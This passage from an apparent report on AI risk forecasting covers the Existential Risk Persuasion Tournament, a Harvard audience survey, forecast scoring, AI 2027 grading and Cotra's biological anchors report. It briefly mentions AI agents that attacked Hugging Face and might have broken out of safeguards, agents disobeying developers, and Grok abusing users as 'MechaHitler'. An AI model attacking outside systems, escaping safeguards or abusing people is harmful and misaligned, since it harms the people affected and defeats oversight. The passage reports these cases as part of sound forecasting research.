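The groups also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Most sceptics did expect AI to outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they explained that the few remaining tasks might be important, that robots would take longer to develop than software, and that people might choose not to use such AI widely. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would leave no clear date for the displacement.

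The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it looks. The groups agreed only when extinction was counted together with much milder outcomes, and they may have had different outcomes in mind. They were far apart on extinction by 2100, but the sceptics gave a median 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by then, twice the worried group's median. No one has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

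The result suggests that the sceptics were not complacent. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree enormously about probabilities but much less about what governments should do. They would probably still disagree about how urgently governments should act, since someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has more reason to wait for better evidence.

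Part of the disagreement about timing was about how society would respond to early signs of danger. This question came up again in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert in that survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% without that condition, but they were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

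The last explanation was that the groups saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Both sides summarised the sceptics' objection to those arguments as, roughly, a lack of real-life examples.

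These differences also affected whom people trusted. The worried group gave great weight to the crux about safety researchers halving their estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered it said it would not change their own estimates. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

### An hour at Harvard

People who have not yet taken a side are easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised common objections, and another 13 taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the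 audience's answers to the same survey before and after the event.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies developing it went largely unimpeded. People chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which sounds like a jump of 20 points. But the ranges are wide, so a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median by a whole range. The mean, taking the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change their answer. Those who said they already knew the most about the subject moved least:

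| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing about them. The average change was slightly larger in absolute size among the experts than among those who had heard "a great deal", but eight of the ten experts gave the same answer twice, so the average of −4 comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. With two people, the difference could just as well be chance.

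The rest of the pattern is consistent with sensible updating. People hearing an argument for the first time learn something from it, while those who have heard it many times have already taken it into account and would be counting it twice if they changed their estimates again. The groups also began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

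People who became more worried also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares treat as evidence of real updating. But a persuasive speaker can produce both changes whether or not he is right. Confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little about the subject, and an hour gives a newcomer little time to find the weak points in an argument. The survey also did not measure whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

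Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift. The ratio compares the hypothesis that a person who changed their answer had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, the proportion in the data, with the hypothesis that up and down were equally likely. It is strong evidence that the upward moves were not a fluke, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous, and it doesn't show whether good arguments or social pressure caused the shift. Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator at the event they studied, so a replication by people who had no part in it would be stronger evidence.

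The audience was also far from typical, and people who find the idea of extinction from AI absurd probably did not attend. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The audience's median starting estimate was 50%, compared with a median of 5% when AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies went unimpeded.

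Measured in odds, the lay audience at Harvard and the informed groups shifted by similar amounts. The audience's mean odds rose by a factor of about 1.3. Over eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.33. The audience shifted much faster, though, and heard only one main speaker. In percentage points, the sceptics' shift looks tiny because they started so low. Even if their odds had tripled, they would have reached only 0.3%, and they would still have seemed hardly to move next to people at 20%.

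### Stubbornness, distrust of theory or reasonable disagreement

The 2023 study offers some evidence that the two sides were not simply stubborn. The worried participants who cited policy did revise their views when governments began to act, and the median sceptic would have become ten times as worried if METR had found the dangerous abilities. The sceptics also should not have expected to move much. Under the expected-credence rule, someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so a group of eleven such people should expect at most about one of them to get there. The rule does not explain why so few of the worried group fell to 12.5%, since someone at 25% could coherently have assigned up to an 86% chance to falling that far at some point.

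Stubbornness may still be part of the answer. A reader commenting on the institute's summary argued that the worried group had more reason to resist changing its mind. If that group is right, its members may be among the most important people in history, and stories about the end of the world give people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster would have lost very little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader admitted that superforecasters could also be biased. They built their reputation on questions where it is usually right to predict no dramatic change, which could make them slow to recognise an exception.

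A difference in how much the two groups trust theoretical arguments fits the evidence better, because it explains how the sceptics could understand the arguments and repeat them accurately without being persuaded. But the study didn't test whether this difference extends beyond AI. Another reader noted that if the worried participants trust long arguments only when these lead to an AI catastrophe, they may be defending an idea because they are attached to it. A third suggested that their position left them little choice but to rely on such arguments. Nobody has built an AI more capable than humans in every way, so a sceptic can point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break from that record has to explain, step by step, why the future will be different.

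The first reader accepted this but didn't think it was an excuse. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so if one fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good track records, its supporters should trust it less. That point is fair, but its strength depends on whether a good record on short-term political questions shows skill at judging arguments about new technology, which the two sides dispute.

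Researchers could test whether trust in theoretical arguments goes with accuracy by giving both groups multi-step arguments about subjects where the organisers know the answer but the participants don't, then seeing who trusts the arguments and who is right. The institute lists this question among those it would like to study. A finding from 2022 suggests that something more general than views about AI is involved, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They may trust theory more, or they may just find disasters easier to imagine.

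The disagreement could also be reasonable, with each person responding correctly to the arguments from a different starting point. The same reader compared it to philosophy, where arguments with plausible premises fully convince the philosophers who make them but not most of their colleagues. But estimates of 0.12% and 20% can't both be accurate, and people who respect their opponents' judgement have a reason to move towards their opponents' estimates even if they find no fault in their own reasoning. If each group had given equal weight to its own median and the other's, both would have ended at 10% by a simple average, or at 1.7% by averaging the logarithms of the odds. The groups didn't converge like this, even though most participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

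Participants may have been reporting their inside views, which don't take other people's disagreement into account. Each gave a single estimate, so we can't tell whether a sceptic who estimated 0.12% had already adjusted for the worried group's views. Asking for both an inside view and an all-things-considered view at the start and the end would show whether people had rejected the other side's arguments, its judgement or both. For now, the evidence supports explaining the disagreement by a mixture of different starting points and different levels of trust in theory, though we don't know how much stubbornness on both sides contributed.

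### When both sides can run an experiment

Scientists who disagree about other subjects don't always converge either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought that each theory had evolved a little, or that they now knew when each one holds. One objected to the question, saying that scientists' prior beliefs are "not relevant for science". The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because it included only people who had finished their projects, not those who quarrelled and gave up.

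Those scholars also had an advantage over people who argue about 2100, because they could often design a study together and look at the result. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with help from language models in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of ethnic minority faces in a display of many faces, and specifically about whether the overestimate is larger when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewer lives.

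The language models extracted each camp's claims, identified where they conflicted and proposed experiments that could decide between them. The researchers then refined the designs and registered them in advance, so that neither side could change the test after seeing the data. They ran two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps grew closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

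Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the agreement may have come entirely from the experiments. The language models mainly reduce the work of preparing. The 2023 study needed moderators, dozens of hour-long calls and about 250 ideas for cruxes to produce a few good questions, and a language model could draft a list of such ideas in minutes.

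Some disputes about AI risk would suit this approach. Nora and Felix disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have broken out with their usual safeguards on. A model could set out each person's assumptions and propose a test, and both could write down their predictions before someone ran the test in a sealed environment. They could not settle their disagreement about 2100 this way. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process feel fairer, but people arguing about whether AI can be trusted may not accept one in that role.

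## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

Worried and sceptical forecasters remained far apart on AI risk after months of discussion, but some of their forecasts of nearer events have since resolved. Scoring those forecasts is the closest researchers can get to the feedback a weather forecaster receives. They then have to decide how much a good record on a few years of AI progress should count when the same person forecasts a catastrophe.

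### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens. The one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and the one who said 40% scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If the event hadn't happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

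The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster's real credence is p and she reports f, her expected score is

p × (f − 1)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't do anything about the last term, so she does best by making the first one zero and reporting p.

We can learn very little from a single score. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with verdicts, includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematics problem with a $1 million reward) in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong on about four in ten of her 60% forecasts.

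Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts by the probability given and comparing each group with how often the events happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. But calibration isn't enough by itself. If half of a hundred questions about AI turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another says 90% to fifty questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% to the other fifty, of which five do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because she can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

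The Brier score barely separates forecasters on very unlikely events. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by only about 0.0001.

### Fixing the question, the deadline and the judge

Forecasters need to settle all three in advance, because afterwards people can use any of them to make the same forecast look good or bad. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The best score when they wrote was 72%. When they graded the prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they counted a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside reader, in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had already credited the same model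 with 80% and a newer one with 82% at the end of September, and found the forecast remarkably close.

The forecasters calculated that models had made about a fifth of the predicted gain (2.5 points out of 13), while the outsider calculated that they had made three fifths by August and three quarters by the end of September. The forecast should have specified which list of scores to consult and an exact date.

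Vague wording also makes forecasts harder to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) registers sceptical forecasts publicly so that the forecaster can claim credit for them later, which is good practice. But its first prediction is that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027. The Hugging Face incident terrified some people and left others unmoved, so the forecaster and his critics could both claim to have been right. If he had predicted that no AI agent would break into an outside company without instructions, it would be clear whether he was right. Enthusiasts make vague predictions too. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* calls this mostly false, but hard to judge because models are so much better at some things than at others.

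Forecasters can be unsure whether their own predictions came true, even when the question looked clear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After several news reports of AI proving theorems, he decided he had been wrong, but when he looked more closely he found the result ambiguous.

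Tests of AI can also turn out to be faulty or change after the forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. A forecaster who predicts a score of 95% on a test like the second may be right about what models can do and still be marked wrong, because a capable model would not give the answers listed as correct for the invalid questions. METR replaced its set of tasks in early 2026, so the AI 2027 forecasters had to convert their predictions of task length before they could grade them. A good forecasting question specifies the version of the test and how the forecast will be scored if someone corrects or withdraws that test.

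The State of AI Report, an annual industry review run by investors, has published sensible rules of this kind. According to its *Predictions* (2026), each prediction has an event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. The grading can still be disputed. One forecast was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". The State of AI Report marked it as a hit because a Chinese model came first on a ranking for web development, but acknowledged that this was not an overall lead. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is therefore 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. We can't judge whether either rate is good without knowing how hard the predictions were.

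### How the 2022 forecasters did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a better test, because its participants gave probabilities and answered the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability the two groups had given to four results in AI that came about:

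| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The median expert expected AI to win gold at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. If we treat all four results as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

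The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the other three results 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times as much. All four depend heavily on whether language models would improve quickly after 2022, so multiplying these ratios would count much of the same evidence four times. The product is about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI if the questions were independent. Treating them as a single question and comparing each group's average probability gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. The right figure is probably nearer to 2.5 than to 65.

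Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This may be partly because experts tended to expect faster change, which doesn't always happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so this doesn't show that the AI experts were merely lucky. But it does show that a general habit of expecting rapid technological change would have made forecasters seem insightful about AI and naive about climate.

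Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't require special understanding of AI.

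The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

Accuracy on real outcomes was not linked to higher or lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar, writing with the institute, had earlier reported that people who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates. Among the AI experts, the best fifth at this task (only five people) gave a median chance of extinction of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. Sceptics could reasonably have taken this as a sign that better forecasters agreed with them. The newer result is only weak evidence that no connection exists, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, many of them related, and that would hide a moderate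 correlation.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. In 2026, the institute judged from recent test results that the panel's median expert was probably still underestimating progress substantially. Underestimating progress seems to be a hard habit to break, since by then anyone who followed the subject knew how the 2022 forecasts had turned out.

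Forecasters don't always err in that direction, though. In a survey of predictions for 2025, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the AI Futures Project puts the actual score at 81%. The same people expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. Whether the forecasters seem to have expected too much or too little from AI therefore depends on which prediction one checks.

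### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The tournament's participants answered separate questions, but AI 2027 is a story that gives probabilities for few of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it or check its calibration. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine, even if the story as a whole is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.

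In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared 15 numerical predictions from its scenario AI 2027 with what had happened. Overall, the measures had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

They then stretched the rest of the story's timeline to match. AI 2027 was published in April 2025 and described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which put automated coding about 21 months away. At 65% of that speed, automating coding takes 32 months, which moves it to the end of 2027, and superintelligence moves to mid-2029. To allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, they added roughly another year to the superintelligence date and half a year to the coding date.

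The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The authors thought that counting every prediction equally gave computing too much weight, so they averaged within each category first. Equal counting would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, automated coding would arrive in about May 2027, some seven months earlier than at 65%. Their reason for averaging by category is plausible, but they hadn't committed to that method before they saw the results.

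The authors graded their own work, which is awkward even for honest people. They were harsher than the outsider who graded the same software test, and they chose the average that made their story look worse. The length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one of their curves and 0.66 times the pace predicted by another, which they had published by mistake, and they reported both figures. But readers have to take many of their judgements on trust. For example, the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how useful AI was at the starting point, in early 2025, as one of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

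In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. The apparent acceleration may partly reflect a change in the list of predictions, because the group had removed the old ones, including the mid-2025 software test on which it had done badly. Its biggest error was on a survey of how much attention the public pays to AI, and it wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure. It may have, since AI did seem to get more attention than the survey suggested, but forecasters are much more likely to question a measure after it has gone against them. The group admitted a clear miss on China, which had not merged its AI projects as the story described.

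Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

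Within nine months, the story's prediction about AI's effect on research went from being judged one of its worst to being judged too conservative. Both judgments are shaky because nobody measures this effect directly. *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 below 50%, and argues that many people should have made the same change months before METR's report.

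Outside graders can reduce the problem of self-marking, and they can also commit in advance to what would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to judge. The scorecard's writer also published what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can point to those conditions if he later refuses to reverse one.

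### Bets

A bet makes careless forecasting expensive and requires both sides to agree on terms. It is also evidence of a person's credence. Someone willing to risk $100 to win $300 presumably thinks she has at least a 25% chance of winning, since 100/(100 + 300) is a quarter.

The programmer Victor Taelin publicly offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, using software that checks each step. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false. His terms included a deadline and a definition much narrower than most people's idea of AGI, but he made himself the standard of comparison and named no odds. If he wanted even odds, he was claiming a credence of at least 50%, but if he wanted ten to one, a credence of 9% would have been enough to justify the bet.

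Bets on catastrophe are harder to arrange, because the winner could never collect. One solution is to pay the worried person in advance. Suppose Nora gives Felix $100 today, and he promises to pay her $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. This is effectively a loan at about 7% a year. If a bank would lend Felix the money at 5%, he should borrow from the bank instead, however frightened he is, because the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. His refusal of Nora's bet would therefore reveal almost nothing about what he believes.

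### Whether accuracy about progress earns trust about risk

In 2015 a journalist attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and was dismayed by how much people talked about AI. He wrote that the movement was letting speculation distract it from helping the world's poorest people. Eleven years later, he thinks he was plainly wrong. The people he met expected AI to become enormously important when most computer scientists, companies and governments showed little sign of agreeing. He now trusts them much more, partly because two forecasters from the same circle made very accurate predictions about 2025. Their main error was underestimating revenue.

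His argument is about method as much as results. In 2015, people could only make the case for powerful AI through theory and long extrapolation, and he had dismissed such reasoning as frivolous. It then worked. The case for catastrophe relies on the same sort of reasoning, so one success should make us somewhat more willing to listen to the next argument. He is careful about how far this goes. When members of this group predict that the economy will grow by 30% a year, he is still extremely sceptical, but he no longer dismisses them. (He now works for a funder of AI safety research, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

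Selective memory makes forecasting records look better than they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, praises a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo imagined the next five years of AI. "He got it all right," Alexander writes, then corrects himself and lists exceptions. People remember the post because so much of it came true, but many other people made bold forecasts that are now forgotten. Alexander mentions one such group, the Extropians, whose technological predictions often went badly wrong. A fair test would choose the forecasters first and then collect everything they had predicted.

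Some of the forecasts in Kokotajlo's post were wrong. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in propaganda written by AI, which did not happen. He foresaw many of the capabilities, though he sometimes expected them later than they arrived, and he overestimated at least one harm. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that predicting what AI can do and predicting what will happen as a result are different skills.

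The main argument against transferring trust from one kind of forecast to the other is that they rest on different premises. An accurate record on test scores may not even show when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean, because only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards human-level AI. Someone can also be right about most parts of a forecast but wrong about the one that matters. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an earlier forecast of powerful AI by Cotra. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and what computing would cost, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

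The step from powerful AI to catastrophe is larger still. After the 2022 tournament, organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The second question covered extinction from any cause, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.) Capability forecasts matter, since assuming AGI raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold. But the experts' estimate was still six times theirs, compared with about nine times before. A superforecaster could therefore admit to having been completely wrong about the pace of AI and still put the risk of extinction at only 1%.

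Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether trust carries over. Ingrid and Tom disagree about two premises, and both think there is no risk without powerful AI. A researcher who trusts them equally averages their answers to each premise:

| | Ingrid | Tom | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2070 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| It causes a catastrophe, if it arrives | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |
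| Risk of catastrophe | 27% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

Over the next few years, Ingrid forecasts progress so much better than Tom that the researcher adopts Ingrid's 90% for the first premise. If the researcher thinks this track record isn't evidence about who is right on the second premise, she keeps her own 15.5% for it and puts the overall risk at 14%. If she thinks it shows that Ingrid is right on the second premise too, she adopts Ingrid's overall estimate of 27%.

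Most people would choose something in between. Suppose the researcher thinks that whoever judges the danger better had a 60% chance of also judging progress better. She should then give Ingrid 60% of the weight on the second premise, which raises that premise's probability to 18.4% and the overall risk to about 17%. Her estimate has doubled. About two thirds of the increase comes from learning that powerful AI is likely, and the other third from trusting Ingrid more about its dangers.

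The main dispute is over the 60%. The tournament's near-zero correlations suggest it shouldn't be far above 50%, but they are too uncertain to rule out something like 60%. The former journalist would probably put it higher, since he thinks the same style of reasoning produced both kinds of forecast. A sceptic could reply that people who expect dramatic change will do well in any period of rapid progress, whether or not they understand its dangers. For now, a modest increase in trust seems right. Adopting Ingrid's 27% because she was right about a mathematics contest would be a much bigger mistake than ignoring her success.

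Researchers could learn more by scoring forecasts closer to the second premise, such as whether AI agents will disobey their developers, how much damage they will do and how quickly governments will respond. These forecasts are harder to grade. The same discussion of the AI 2027 grading includes a complaint that nobody can mark a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer abuse or threaten people unprompted in ways as extreme as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The grading lists this as a possible counterexample but leaves open whether it counts, because users had provoked some of the behaviour and some was unprompted.

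## Publishing reasoning before it is finished

A forecast can be scored only if its author wrote it down before the outcome was known, and critics can't correct an argument they haven't read. Researchers therefore have to decide how finished their reasoning should be before they share it. Early readers may find a mistake before anyone builds on it, but they may also keep quoting a number after the author has dropped it.

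The most private option is to send a draft to a few colleagues, usually as an online document with comments in the margin. Researchers can also publish a rough thought as a short forum post, which readers expect less of than an essay. The Effective Altruism Forum has also run draft amnesty events, which invite people to post drafts they would probably never finish. The first lasted a day in 2022, and later ones lasted a week. Authors put a notice at the top warning that the text may be unpolished or unchecked, and can say what kind of feedback they want. Because everyone lowers their standards at once, a rough post doesn't make its author look careless. Nobody seems to have measured whether these drafts attract more corrections than ordinary posts.

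An author can also invite comments on a long report while it is still a draft. The best-known example in AI forecasting is Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors".

### The biological anchors draft

Cotra, who later helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, was working at Open Philanthropy when she wrote the report. It asks when someone could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an explainer from Astral Codex Ten, describes the first steps. Estimate how much computing the human brain does, work out how much computing it would take to train a neural network that does as much, and adjust for future improvements in algorithms. Cotra then asked when falling prices and growing budgets would make that much computing affordable. If growth is steady, the answer is

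years to wait = log(computing needed / computing available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Here "computing" includes the gains from better algorithms. Nobody knew how much a transformative system would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. One of the largest, 10^45 calculations, was an estimate of all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had needed about 10^23. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

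She posted the report in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a link to an open folder. She said she had worked mostly on the structure of the argument and that the numbers were "very much in flux". She asked people not to share excerpts such as a single graph on Twitter, because the report might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. Readers could also run the model and see what values other people had chosen for its inputs.

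Some of the criticism predated the post. David Roodman reviewed an earlier version in April 2020, though his review only appeared in the public folder in 2022. His main objection in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* was to the draft's "ecumenical" approach. One commenter called the report the best thing ever written on the subject, then listed the inputs they thought were wrong. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021 because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

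In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that she no longer required a system that could do nearly all scientific work. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She thanked a few well-informed people, including Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, for this and another large change. Because she had published her new numbers, commenters could check them, and they quickly noticed something odd. She gave a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, which meant that the chance per year would halve after 2026 and then nearly triple after 2030.

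Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the largest mistake was Cotra's estimate that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Her main source had found that the computing needed to match an old image-recognition program halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest came from relying on an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

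With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that she had expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold each year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. To see how much that matters, suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing as was available in 2020. The formula gives a wait of about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. (Cotra's own model was more complicated and gave later dates.)

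She had admitted in the draft that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. A blogger called Nostalgebraist quoted this admission in a critique, although his main complaint was about the price of computing, which turned out to matter much less. Another reviewer, Marius Hobbhahn, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. The draft did attract the right criticism, and her admission made the weak spot easy to find, but the criticism took about two years to arrive.

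*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one bad input was the main problem. It argues that estimating how much computing transformative AI needs was always the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Yudkowsky's objection to her method still stands. Because Cotra published her steps as well as the date, both sides can at least point to the step they think failed.

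### Numbers that outlive their caveats

Despite Cotra's request, many people remembered little of the report except the year 2050. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held badly mistaken views about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views had controlled funding. One reader thought critics were treating a median as a firm prediction. For comparison, a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about thirty more years, but that figure was not a prediction that she would die in 2020.

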